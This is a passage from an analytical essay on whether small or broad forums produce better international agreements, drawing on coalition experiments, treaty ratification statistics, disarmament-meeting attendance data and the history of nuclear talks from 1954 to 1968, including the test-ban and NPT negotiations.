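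### Agreements that need a minimum number

Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states ratify them. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) let players vote on such a requirement before deciding whether to join.

A hypothetical example shows why requiring everyone to take part might work. Each of five players can pay 10 towards a common good, and each payment gives every player 4, including those who don't pay. If all five pay, each receives 20, a net gain of 10. A player who drops out while the others continue gets 16 without paying, so everyone has a reason to leave. But if the agreement holds only while all five take part, a player who leaves ends it and gets nothing, so staying is the better choice.

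Now suppose three payments are enough and further ones add nothing. An agreement of three gives each member 12 for a payment of 10, a gain of 2, while the two outsiders gain 12 each. The three should still sign, because a gain of 2 is better than none.

In the experiment, the minimum requirement was highly effective when the best outcome needed every player. When the best outcome needed only some players, they often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions. McEvoy and colleagues think concern for equity may be the reason, since the requirement let some players benefit without contributing.

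The results differed from those of the three-player games. Subjects readily formed a small group when the outsider did worse than they did, but often refused when the outsider did better. Both situations can arise with weapons. A state outside a supplier group may lose access to technology, while a state outside a force-level agreement may keep its whole arsenal as its rivals cut theirs. The experiment suggests that governments might reject an agreement of the second kind even when it would make its members safer.

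Requiring everyone to join solves this problem only if everyone wants the agreement to succeed, as the players did when their earnings depended on it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and it still has not entered into force. The requirement gives each of the 44 a veto, and some of them may prefer to keep the option of testing.

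Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, studied how much an agreement can demand of its members. As the theory predicts, few players joined a coalition that required members to contribute the amount that would maximise their joint payoff. This fits the supposed trade-off between depth and breadth. Contrary to the theory, coalitions that required less did not attract more members. Groups did substantially better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all.

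The same rule made the agreement among thirty states shallow in the earlier weapons example. It worked better here, perhaps because players who had helped to set the terms, and could not be forced above their own proposal, had less reason to stay out. If so, how members arrive at a modest limit may matter as much as the limit itself. The finding supports giving states a part in the drafting, but the players were all in similar positions, whereas a country with thousands of warheads and one with none would approach proposing a minimum differently.

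### Larger groups

Most experiments so far have used small groups, and their results may not hold for a conference of 65 or 191 states. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) explained in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* that researchers kept groups small because laboratories have limited space and computers, and because paying a hundred people enough to motivate them is expensive. Researchers had often assumed that large groups behave like small ones.

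That assumption looks wrong for the founding of institutions. In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied whether groups would set up an institution that punishes members who do not contribute. Larger groups were about 45 per cent more likely to fail, in relative terms. For example, if small groups failed 40 times in 100, larger ones would fail about 58 times.

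Individual preferences were similar in small and large groups, so the larger groups had not simply drawn more stubborn people. Detemple and Kosfeld identify two obstacles: the voting rule, and the fact that people who had declined to take part became more reluctant to change their minds as the group grew. The voting rule recalls the arithmetic of consensus, which treats each state's willingness as fixed. The growing reluctance makes matters worse than that arithmetic implies, because a reluctant member can apparently be won over in a small group, but less easily in a large one.

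The result is among the better experimental arguments for a restricted forum. It does not quite show that a large forum must shrink, because part of the problem came from the group's voting rule. A large forum could change its voting rule and keep its membership, though powerful states might then ignore its decisions. The experiment also did not allow for blocs.

### Opinions outside the room

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) used a survey experiment to find out what makes members of the public regard an international body as legitimate. Respondents read different descriptions of an institution, so differences in their answers could be traced to the descriptions. Dellmuth and colleagues distinguished a body's procedures from its performance, and considered whether each was democratic, technocratic or fair. For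 instance, wide participation makes a procedure more democratic, and using expert knowledge makes it more technocratic.

Both procedure and performance affected legitimacy, and this held for all three qualities. Respondents evidently did not treat good results as a complete substitute for a good process, or the reverse. More of these qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies.

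The result does not establish that the public will forgive a closed security forum more easily than a closed economic one, though this is plausible. A quality can matter to fewer kinds of institution and still matter a good deal to those. The distinction would also be hard to apply to AI, which is an economic subject when governments discuss jobs and trade and a security subject when they discuss weapons.

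Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, addresses the concern that small climate clubs have less domestic public support than talks under the UN climate convention. He considers several features that might help a club: the share of emissions it covers, the structure of its commitments, benefits reserved for members, and sanctions on non-members. These features are not obviously equivalent. A club that covers most emissions can claim to be dealing with the problem, while one that punishes outsiders may please voters in member countries but antagonise the governments it hopes to recruit.

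In survey experiments in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, voters were more likely to back costly climate policies when other countries were adopting them too. They also thought the policies would work better and that the burden was more fairly shared. Earlier experiments had found no meaningful effect of this kind, so the point is not settled. These findings concern how many countries adopt a policy rather than how many negotiate it. A small forum could therefore satisfy voters who care only about broad adoption, if many states later adopted its rules.

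Delegates are closer to the choice of forum than members of the public, who rarely make it. In a 2015 study reported by Linköping University, Mattias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi surveyed delegates at the UN climate talks about alternative forums and found that their views differed between parts of the world. Hjerpe took this as a reason to coordinate the UN negotiations with other initiatives, and saw signs that the climate convention was becoming an umbrella for them. Because the survey had no experimental treatments, it cannot show what would change delegates' minds.

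### From subjects to diplomats

The incentive to exclude probably carries over to diplomacy best. It requires only that a smaller group can do better for its members than the full group would, and that a deal with fewer partners is easier to reach. Both are often true between states. In the laboratory, people act on this incentive even when a modest payment to the outsider would leave everyone better off. The existence of a restricted forum is therefore weak evidence that restriction was necessary, since its founders may have chosen it because it benefited them.

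A credible threat to exclude should also be valuable in arms control and AI governance where members control something that an expelled state would miss, such as nuclear fuel or advanced chips.

The outsider's weakness is the least realistic part of these games. In the experiment by Funaki and colleagues, two players who excluded the third and split the points equally each got 30 more than they would have from an equal three-way split, and the excluded player could do nothing about it. If that player had been able to impose a loss of more than 30 points on each of the others, exclusion would have left the pair worse off. A state left out of an arms agreement may be able to impose such a loss. Reshuffling the groups also gave an excluded player little chance of taking revenge in a later round, whereas states keep the same neighbours.

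The games also leave out secrecy. The players knew how many points there were to divide, and nobody had to reveal a military weakness to prove that they were complying. We can therefore learn little from the games about the trade-off between transparency and security, which is perhaps the strongest reason for keeping some talks small. The small payments are another limitation, though it is hard to say in which direction they skew the results. A diplomat with national survival at stake might be more ruthless about excluding a weak state, or more anxious about offending one that could become dangerous.

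The games and the surveys seem to disagree on fairness. Most players in the three-person games excluded somebody when it paid, while survey respondents gave weight to fair procedures and fair results. This is partly because the players earned money by excluding others, whereas the respondents gave up nothing by preferring fairness. Proposers were also members of the group, while survey respondents were judging an international body from outside. The findings are compatible if founders tend to underestimate how much the people they leave out will mind.

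Laboratory experiments offer some support for that reading. Subjects who disliked the terms gave up money to reject low offers or block an agreement that favoured free riders, which they could do because they had a veto. The excluded player in a three-person game had no veto and could only accept zero, so the experiment could not measure how much the other two would have lost through that player's resentment. A state outside a treaty, however, can refuse to join it, which is a risk for founders who plan to negotiate first and recruit later.

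## Counts of treaties and of attendance at disarmament meetings

States that negotiate a treaty first and recruit other members later need to know which terms will deter other states from joining. Ratification records offer some evidence, because they show which treaties states chose to join. They are less useful for judging whether agreements made by fewer states are deeper, better monitored or longer lasting.

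### Which treaties states join

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted the ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols up to 2006. All were open to every country, yet the number of ratifications per treaty ranged from 1 to 180. Bernauer and colleagues recorded whether each text set numerical targets, such as a cut in emissions, and whether it provided for monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement or help with the costs of compliance. They then estimated how ratifications varied with each feature, controlling for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

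| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (could be chance) |
| Enforcement | +6% (could be chance) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for any member | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Bernauer and colleagues found that only targets deterred states from joining treaties, though they had expected monitoring and enforcement to do so too. They conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more members.

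This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the coding is coarse. A treaty that requires an annual self-report and one that provides for inspections both count as having monitoring. The researchers tried finer scales, but many categories were nearly empty and the coding became less reliable. They accept that most monitoring and enforcement clauses in these treaties may have been too weak to deter anybody.

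The yes-or-no coding also hides differences between members' obligations. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change counts as a treaty with targets, and 109 states had ratified it, but its targets applied only to a listed group of countries. Most of the others gave up very little by joining. Gilligan thought unequal obligations like these could remove the trade-off between depth and breadth, but the coding cannot distinguish a treaty that has them from one that binds everyone equally.

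The very large figure for assistance to developing countries probably overstates the effect of aid because, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, negotiators who want nearly every state to join are more likely to offer it. Still, the association was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if aid persuaded some of them to join.

Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether states prefer treaties whose governing body decides unanimously, which gives every member a veto, and found no sign that they do. Founders who offer newcomers a veto may therefore gain few members by it.

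### A random sample of treaties

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) uses a random sample of the agreements that states had registered with the United Nations, which then numbered more than 50,000. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders judged what had made cooperation difficult in each case, such as a temptation to cheat. A different set answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's design. Separating the two tasks is useful because a coder who knew that a treaty provided for inspectors might assume that its drafters had feared cheating.

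*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) reports that just over half of the agreements in its sample provide for monitoring. Among disarmament agreements, 63 per cent give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Disarmament agreements make up only part of one of the four subject groups, so the 63 per cent probably rests on few cases. It still suggests that states can accept outside monitoring on a sensitive subject. But the figure cannot show how often states refused it, because the sample excludes talks that broke down over inspection.

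Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishment provisions, compared with a much smaller share of the security agreements. States can still punish violations without such a provision. Koremenos (2011) argues that states sometimes leave punishment out of a text to accommodate very different parties, even though all of them understand that it could follow. The United States, for example, threatened South Korea's reactor supply without relying on a clause in the NPT. Coding a treaty from its text may therefore make it look shallower than it is, and the error is likely to be larger for treaties with many, varied members.

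Legal form is also a poor measure of depth. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps (2018) describes a conflict in nuclear cooperation. States that fear others will cheat have reason to prefer a more legalised agreement, but such an agreement also constrains them. Two governments might avoid a treaty because of those constraints and still make large cuts, as Washington and Moscow did with their short-range nuclear weapons. A sample of registered treaties would miss such cuts. If small groups find informal deals of this kind easier to make, counts of treaties leave out part of what restricted forums achieve.

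The evidence on how long agreements last is thinner. Most agreements in Koremenos's sample have a fixed term, including over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. These figures reflect what the parties planned, not how long the agreements survived. The NPT, for example, had an initial term of 25 years, but its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

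*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones, although the broad ones leave everyone better off. Some prominent arms treaties do not follow this pattern. The United States left the bilateral treaties on missile defences in 2002 and on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, while the near-universal NPT remains in force. These few examples cannot establish whether narrow agreements generally last longer, and none of the percentages from Koremenos's sample compares small groups of negotiators with large ones.

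### Why a raw correlation misleads

Governments choose a forum to suit the subject, so treaties from small forums could provide for inspection more often even if the forum itself made no difference. For example, suppose ten hard subjects require inspection in any forum and ten easy ones do not. If governments take eight of the hard subjects and two of the easy ones to small forums, 80 per cent of the small-forum treaties will provide for inspection, compared with 20 per cent of the others. This selection can also make small forums look worse than they are, because they handle more of the hard subjects, which may lead to weak terms in any forum.

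Treaty counts have a separate bias because failed talks produce no treaty to count. In the invented figures below, each treaty has a depth score from 0 to 10, and failed talks score 0.

| | Talks begun | Treaties | Average depth per treaty | Average depth per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If wide talks usually fail** | | | | |
| Small forum | 20 | 10 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Wide forum | 20 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
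| **If small talks usually fail** | | | | |
| Small forum | 20 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Wide forum | 20 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |

In the upper half of the table, comparing treaties would show no difference between the forums, although the small forum achieved two and a half times as much per attempt. In the lower half, the small forum's treaties are twice as deep, but the wide forum achieved twice as much per attempt, even without counting the additional states its treaties bind.

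Koremenos codes cooperation problems separately, so a researcher studying the choice of forum can compare agreements that faced similar difficulties. The data still leave out the talks that failed. According to an appendix to the later book, also called *The Continent of International Law*, findings from observed agreements apply more widely if those agreements are, for the relationship under study, effectively a random subset of all the cases of interest. Arms agreements are unlikely to meet this condition, since the talks that collapse are probably those in which inspection or the ratio of forces was hardest to settle. Coe and Vaynman's case histories have an advantage here because they include arms races that no agreement stopped.

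Bernauer and colleagues partly defend their data by arguing that if negotiators produced only treaties that nearly everyone liked, every treaty would attract a similar number of ratifications, but the numbers vary enormously. This shows that some unpopular treaties are adopted, though the most demanding proposals may still have been dropped earlier. Bernauer and colleagues concede that depth and participation may conflict at the bargaining stage, which matters most for choosing a forum.

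### Who attends and who speaks

Ratification records also do not distinguish states that helped write a treaty from those that joined it years later. Attendance lists and records of speeches are a better measure of who took part. Minor (2016) used them in *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums*, a study of 13 forums from 2010 to 2014 for Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Lower-income countries were less likely to attend, speak or hold a formal office, and sent smaller delegations when they attended.

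The gap was especially large in the NPT sessions on particular subjects. All low-income parties had the right to make statements there, but on average only 1 per cent did, according to an e-mail from Minor that Slater (2015) reproduced.

The lists of registered delegates are imperfect evidence of attendance. Article 36's *Women and multilateral disarmament forums* (2015), which uses the same data, notes that some registered delegates never arrive and others join after the list is published. Records of who spoke are clearer, and they allow a direct comparison between who had the right to take part and who did.

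In 2016 a UN working group on nuclear disarmament, open to every state, met in Geneva. *UN nuclear talks* (Minor, 2016) gives the number of states that had spoken individually by the first day of the May session, and Article 36's *State participation at the UN nuclear talks* gives the totals at the end of that session.

| Income group | Entitled to attend | Had spoken by the first day of the May session | Had spoken by its end |
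|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 9% | 15% |
| Lower-middle | 100% | 21% | 24% |
| Upper-middle | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| High | 100% | 31% | 40% |

A high-income state was thus 2.7 times as likely to speak as a low-income one, although both had an equal right to speak. The gap would probably have been wider if the nuclear-armed states, several of which are rich, had not boycotted the meetings. Regions also differed widely, with 52 per cent of the Western group speaking but only 17 per cent of African states.

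The 2016 talks were open to all 193 UN members, which gave 128 states without a seat in the Conference on Disarmament a full right to take part. Nineteen of them, or about 15 per cent, spoke. Article 36's other percentages imply that at least 50 or so states spoke in all, so roughly half of the Conference's members must have spoken. The open forum brought in new speakers, and its chair came from Thailand, which has no seat in the Conference, but states already in the restricted forum were much more likely to speak.

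Practical obstacles explain some of the absences. Of 19 countries and territories without a diplomatic mission in Geneva, only one took part in the May session. But 81 countries with missions there also stayed away, so the lack of a mission accounts for less than a fifth of the absences. Article 36 points out that staff in a small mission must cover many subjects besides disarmament. Low attendance can damage a country's standing. In the exchange that Slater reproduced, a campaigner complained that some people in richer countries doubted that the Marshall Islands was serious about its case against the nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice, because it had not been active enough in UN forums.

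A count of individual speeches may exaggerate the silence of poorer states, since they more often join group statements and may not need to speak again if they agree with their regional group. Speaking less also does not always mean losing the argument. States that had pledged to work for a ban on nuclear weapons were less likely to speak than states that relied on an ally's nuclear weapons (29 per cent compared with 54 per cent), yet most of the countries present in May supported a ban treaty.

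Participation also varied by forum. *Event: Building broad-based initiatives on disarmament* (Minor, 2016) reports that participation was most equal across income groups at meetings on landmines, cluster munitions and the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. It was least equal at meetings of the Conference on Disarmament and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. The subjects of the more equal forums may have mattered as much as their procedures. Ahmad Arafa, a Lebanese diplomat speaking in a personal capacity at the event that Minor describes, observed that the states affected by weapons were often developing countries. These countries had more reason to attend a meeting on landmines than one on a subject that seemed remote.

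More recent counts mostly cover women's participation. Women made up about a quarter of state delegates in Article 36's data for 2010 to 2014. UNIDIR's *Effective, inclusive participation can offer a path out of paralysis* (2024) uses a slightly different measure and reports that women are 34 per cent of accredited disarmament diplomats. UNODA collects data on speakers in most forums and has published the share who were women for 2021 to 2023. Similar figures by income group would show whether the pattern of 2016 has changed.

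### Applying the counts to security talks

The finding about numerical targets is the most relevant to force-level negotiations, which need such targets. If the finding for environmental treaties also holds for arms control, founding states that agree on ceilings among themselves will probably have difficulty recruiting others. Offering them assistance might help somewhat, as the NPT's promise of help with civil nuclear technology was meant to.

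The finding about monitoring is much less likely to carry over, because a report on emissions seldom exposes a military weakness. Koremenos's figure for disarmament agreements is better evidence, and it somewhat supports the idea that a treaty's members can leave inspection to an international body. It cannot show whether a small or a large group should negotiate the treaty.

The figures by income are only a rough guide to non-aligned states, because India and Brazil are non-aligned but have large diplomatic services. The comparison between states that relied on an ally's nuclear weapons and states that had pledged to work for a ban is a closer guide, though still inexact. It suggests that allied states will speak more than their share even when every state has a seat. However, the counts cover public meetings, and Bennett's interviewees said most of the drafting happened in small groups,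 where the imbalance could be larger or smaller.

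## Nuclear talks from 1954 to 1968 and the part of non-aligned states

Attendance lists and speaking records cover only what delegations did in the meeting room. For the nuclear talks of the 1950s and 1960s, governments have released once-secret letters and cables, so we can compare what some delegations said with what they were trying to do. Governments also changed the membership of these talks twice in eight years, while the subject stayed much the same.

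| Forum | Members | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Committee of Five, 1954–57 | Britain, Canada, France, the United States, the Soviet Union | Four NATO members, one opponent |
| Ten-Nation Committee, 1960 | The same five, with Italy, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania | Five from each alliance |
| Eighteen-Nation Committee, from 1962 | The same ten, with Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) | Five, five and eight, with the French seat empty |

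### From five members to ten

The Sub-Committee of Five belonged to the UN Disarmament Commission, which then had twelve members. It met in private, mainly in London. By 1957 all five had agreed to look for partial measures because a comprehensive plan was out of reach, according to Britain's account in a UN record. The Soviet Union proposed suspending nuclear tests for two or three years, with control posts in the testing countries, and wanted to settle this separately. The Western members would accept a suspension only as part of a wider package, which the Soviet Union rejected. At the last meeting, in September, the Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin declined to set a date or place for another, according to the UN transcript.

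The Soviet Union then said it would not return unless the membership changed. In the United Nations' *719th Plenary Meeting* (1957), Soviet allies complained that four of the five members belonged to NATO and that secrecy had left some seventy governments uninformed. They supported a Soviet proposal for a permanent commission of all 82 UN members, whose officers would help arrange smaller consultations. Opponents thought such a body would be unwieldy and would mostly produce propaganda. According to a United Nations summary, Australia's delegate said the proposal could hardly be taken seriously, given the Soviet attitude to an earlier committee of the whole Assembly.

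The Soviet position had shifted. In August its government had argued that a test ban depended only on the goodwill of the three states then testing, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957). By November it wanted 82 states to take part in the talks. A government outnumbered four to one has a reason to prefer a larger forum whatever it thinks of openness, and the majority has a reason to keep the smaller one.

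The General Assembly added fourteen states to the Disarmament Commission instead. The Soviet bloc objected that most of the enlarged membership still belonged to Western alliances, and the Soviet Union stayed away. In 1958 the Assembly opened the Commission to every UN member, as the Soviet Union had asked. A year later the Soviet Union joined the United States, Britain and France in setting up a separate committee of ten.

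The new committee met in Geneva from March 1960. The U.S. Department of State's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* describes a disagreement about where to begin. The Soviet side wanted a commitment to complete disarmament on a fixed timetable, which it first set at four years. The Western side wanted to start with specific measures that it could verify, such as a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons. On 27 June the Polish chairman of the day refused to let Western delegates speak and declared the conference over. The five Eastern delegations then left.

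The official report blamed the Soviet Union, which had been told that a new American paper was coming. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1960) reported complaints at home and in allied countries that the United States had little new to offer. In *Letter From the Chairman of the U.S. Delegation*, Eaton (1960) also blamed the Soviet side but was franker about his own. He told the Secretary of State that the two sides had never reached concrete negotiations, and that for the Americans the conference had been more a matter of "continuing, backstage negotiation with our Allies", particularly France.

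The Ten-Nation Committee gave both sides equal numbers, which removed the Soviet complaint about being outvoted, but it collapsed within four months. The balance of seats was therefore probably not the main obstacle in 1957 either. Meeting in private did not help much. In Stasavage's model, private talks should reduce posturing, but the committee's rules let delegations brief the press on their own positions, and Eaton thought that everything the Soviet side said was designed for propaganda.

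Eaton concluded that only bilateral talks with the Soviet Union would be productive. The Americans had already tried such talks within the Sub-Committee of Five in 1957, when the head of their delegation gave his Soviet counterpart an informal memorandum at a meeting of only the two delegations, according to a U.S. Department of State document. Eaton also predicted that the Soviet Union would try to enlarge the committee, perhaps by adding China and India.

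### Eighteen seats and two chairmen

India joined the next committee, but China did not. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the membership in 1961. They kept the previous ten members and added eight that were supposed to be outside both alliances, although two of the eight, Brazil and Mexico, belonged to the Rio Pact. The General Assembly endorsed the agreement. France never took its seat, because President de Gaulle expected nothing from the committee and thought the nuclear powers should discuss disarmament among themselves.

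Zorin and Dean (1962) reported on the committee's first eleven weeks in *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*. The chair rotated daily among all members, but the Soviet and American representatives were permanent co-chairmen, who consulted each other on the work and drafted texts for the other members. On 25 May 1962 they proposed a declaration against war propaganda, and the members approved it the same day. Four days later the Soviet Union withdrew its support, and the declaration lapsed. Evidently, a text the co-chairmen agreed on could pass within hours, and either of them could block it.

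The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a test ban in their own conference from October 1958 to January 1962, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). When that conference failed, the three continued as a sub-committee of the new eighteen-nation committee. The other members could debate the test ban in full session and make suggestions, but they did not draft it with the three.

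### The eight-nation memorandum

The three powers disagreed mainly about underground tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but they could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted international inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union said inspections would let NATO spy on its territory. This was an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. On 16 April 1962, the eight non-aligned members suggested a way to reduce it.

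Their joint memorandum, which Zorin and Dean attached to their report, proposed the following procedure:

1. Existing national observation posts would watch for explosions, with new posts if the parties agreed on them.
2. An international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries", would process the data and report any explosion or suspicious event.
3. Each party would have to give the commission the facts needed to establish what had happened, and could invite it to visit the site.
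4. If the commission still could not decide, it would consult the party about further steps, including inspection on the spot. The party would give "speedy and full co-operation".
5. The commission would send its assessment to all parties, which could then decide for themselves what to do about the treaty.

The commission would establish the facts and leave governments to decide how to respond. Appointing scientists from non-aligned countries would also weaken the Soviet objection, because the inspectors would not come from NATO. Neither alliance would have trusted the other's inspectors as much.

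But the memorandum left open whether a state could refuse an inspection. According to a United Nations transcript, the Soviet delegate relied on the words "could invite" and accused the Western powers of reading compulsory inspection into the text. The Western powers relied on the duty to cooperate. Another United Nations transcript records the eight sponsors' reply that they had offered new ideas, not a complete blueprint for a treaty.

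Both sides found the ambiguity useful. The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation within three days. As the United States was about to begin a series of tests in the Pacific, the Soviet Union also claimed that the text could only mean that tests should stop during the talks. According to a United Nations transcript, a Western delegate later complained in the sub-committee that the Soviet Union kept accepting the memorandum without showing any willingness to negotiate on it.

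The American delegation explained its approach in a confidential cable that May, the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. For four weeks it had addressed all its statements on the test ban primarily to the memorandum, hedging them to avoid accepting anything inconsistent with the American position. This created the impression that the United States was "seriously exploring" the proposal. The delegation also reported that the dispute over interpretation had deterred the sponsors from explaining what they meant, since that would have meant taking sides between East and West. It worried that the Soviet Union might put the Americans in a difficult position by producing a draft treaty based on the memorandum.

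The sponsors then found support in a wider forum, the General Assembly. In November 1962 it considered a proposal from 37 states alongside an Anglo-American one, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. According to a United Nations document, Brazil told the committee that the resulting resolution had confirmed the memorandum's approach. The resolution also recommended that, if the three powers could not agree on a complete ban by the new year, they ban tests everywhere except underground and temporarily suspend underground tests.

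### Ten days in Moscow

By early 1963 the dispute over underground tests had narrowed to the number of inspections allowed each year. The Soviet Union would accept two or three, the United States had come down to seven, and neither would move further. On 15 July, American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in Moscow without the other members of the committee. They set the underground question aside and on 25 July initialled a treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty does not provide for inspectors or a scientific commission.

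The main terms predated the Eighteen-Nation Committee. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that relied on existing means of detection. That November the Soviet Union submitted a draft, which Zorin and Dean also attached, banning tests in the same three environments. Each state would check compliance with its own instruments, and any state could join. The main differences from the eventual treaty were that the draft required a halt to underground tests until the parties agreed on controls and could not take effect without France's signature.

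The eight non-aligned members therefore contributed little to the text of the 1963 treaty. Their most original proposal, the scientific commission, was designed to deal with underground testing, which the three powers left out. They may have made a partial ban easier to accept by recommending one as a fallback, though they had wanted it together with a halt to underground tests.

Three governments finished the Moscow talks in ten days, but the small size of the forum doesn't seem enough to explain this, since the same three had earlier failed in a conference of their own that lasted more than three years. By the time of the Moscow talks, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made the danger of nuclear war more vivid, and the three had given up on the hardest question. Falkner made a similar point about the leaders who reached a short accord at Copenhagen.

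The three original parties also kept control of later changes to the treaty. Any party can propose an amendment, but adopting it requires a majority that includes all three. In 1991 non-aligned states used this procedure to convene a conference on turning the treaty into a complete ban. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and it failed.

### Identical drafts

The two superpowers next turned to the spread of nuclear weapons, a subject that Ireland and Sweden had raised in separate General Assembly resolutions in 1961. The eight non-aligned members helped set the terms in advance by sponsoring a 1965 Assembly resolution calling for a treaty that balanced the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states and served as a step towards disarmament.

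The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the text in private. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts to the committee. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it. In Johnson's view, the two governments kept overall control of the negotiation through these drafts and the joint draft that followed. The other members then proposed amendments, and the text changed in several places before the General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

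| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | In the preamble only | Article VI: every party must pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament |
| Peaceful uses of nuclear energy | A right to develop it and to exchange information | Article IV: also covers equipment and materials, with consideration for developing areas |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | A statement of intent in the preamble | Article V: the benefits must be available to non-nuclear parties |
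| Review | One conference after five years | Article VIII: further conferences every five years if a majority of parties ask |

The drafting of Article VI shows how much the two superpowers would concede. Mexico proposed obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate on a list of measures, including a ban on all tests, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate in good faith but dropped the list. Sweden later secured the phrase "at an early date" for ending the arms race, but this did not set a deadline.

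They refused other requests outright. The treaty requires inspections in every member state except the nuclear-weapon states. It also does not include a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, which several non-aligned governments wanted. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead supported a Security Council resolution promising help to a non-nuclear party threatened with nuclear weapons. Since each could veto Council action, the promise depended on their agreeing at the time.

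Some changes came from America's allies. The treaty's initial 25-year term followed Italian pressure for a limited duration. The inspection article had to suit the members of Euratom, the West European atomic energy community. West Germany influenced the negotiations without a seat on the committee, because the United States needed its signature and consulted it privately. Non-aligned members could speak in Geneva but usually had no comparable access to either drafter.

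### Improvement or management

Johnson credits the committee's non-nuclear members with a significant part in obtaining the disarmament commitment and the right to peaceful technology. On this reading, the eight improved a text the superpowers had written for themselves and made it easier for other governments to accept. The Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and most states eventually joined.

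Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation to the committee for more than a decade, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She argued that the two superpowers competed in armaments but cooperated to avoid real restraint, against the interests of everyone else. Other states could spend years on proposals while the superpowers decided privately what to allow.

The cable of May 1962 is strong evidence for Myrdal's view, at least on the test ban. It shows one superpower pretending to consider the non-aligned states' memorandum and benefiting from their reluctance to take sides. But each superpower was using the memorandum against the other in 1962, so the cable does not show them acting together. Their cooperation is much clearer in the identical drafts of 1967.

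The cable also suggests that the eight had some influence. The American delegation advised that any new American proposal should be "at least superficially" related to theirs, and worried about what would happen if the Soviet Union turned the memorandum into a treaty. But the eight influenced how the United States presented its position, and there is little sign that they changed the position itself.

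The difference between the two treaties probably comes from whose consent each required. The three nuclear powers could end most atmospheric testing by stopping their own tests, so they did not need the eight to agree. The NPT needed the consent of the states that could have built nuclear weapons, the sellers in Verdier's model. The non-aligned members won concessions when they had something to withhold, but these were fairly small for the superpowers, since a duty to negotiate left both arsenals intact.

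The reviews held every five years may have been the most durable gain. They gave governments a regular occasion to complain that the nuclear powers had not kept their promise, but no way to enforce it.

### India, China and France

Three of the eight, Brazil, Burma and India, abstained when the Assembly approved the treaty, and India announced that it would not sign. India had taken part from the beginning and had sponsored both the memorandum of 1962 and the principles of 1965, so it could not claim that it had not been consulted.

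India objected to the treaty's unequal terms and wanted the five nuclear powers to stop producing weapons as part of the bargain. It also worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. The treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, so China could join as a nuclear-weapon state or stay out and have no obligations under the treaty. India regarded the Security Council's promise as inadequate protection.

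India also objected that the treaty barred non-nuclear states from conducting peaceful nuclear explosions, which some governments then thought useful for mining and excavation. Article V promised these states access to the benefits of such explosions, but India did not want to depend on the nuclear powers for the technology. In 1974 it exploded a device that it called peaceful. States that exported nuclear technology responded by tightening their rules.

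India, Sweden and Mexico all had seats in the committee. Sweden and Mexico joined the resulting treaty, but a seat was not enough to persuade India to do so. The nuclear powers might have persuaded it with real limits on their own arsenals or a guarantee against China that was compatible with non-alignment, but they offered neither.

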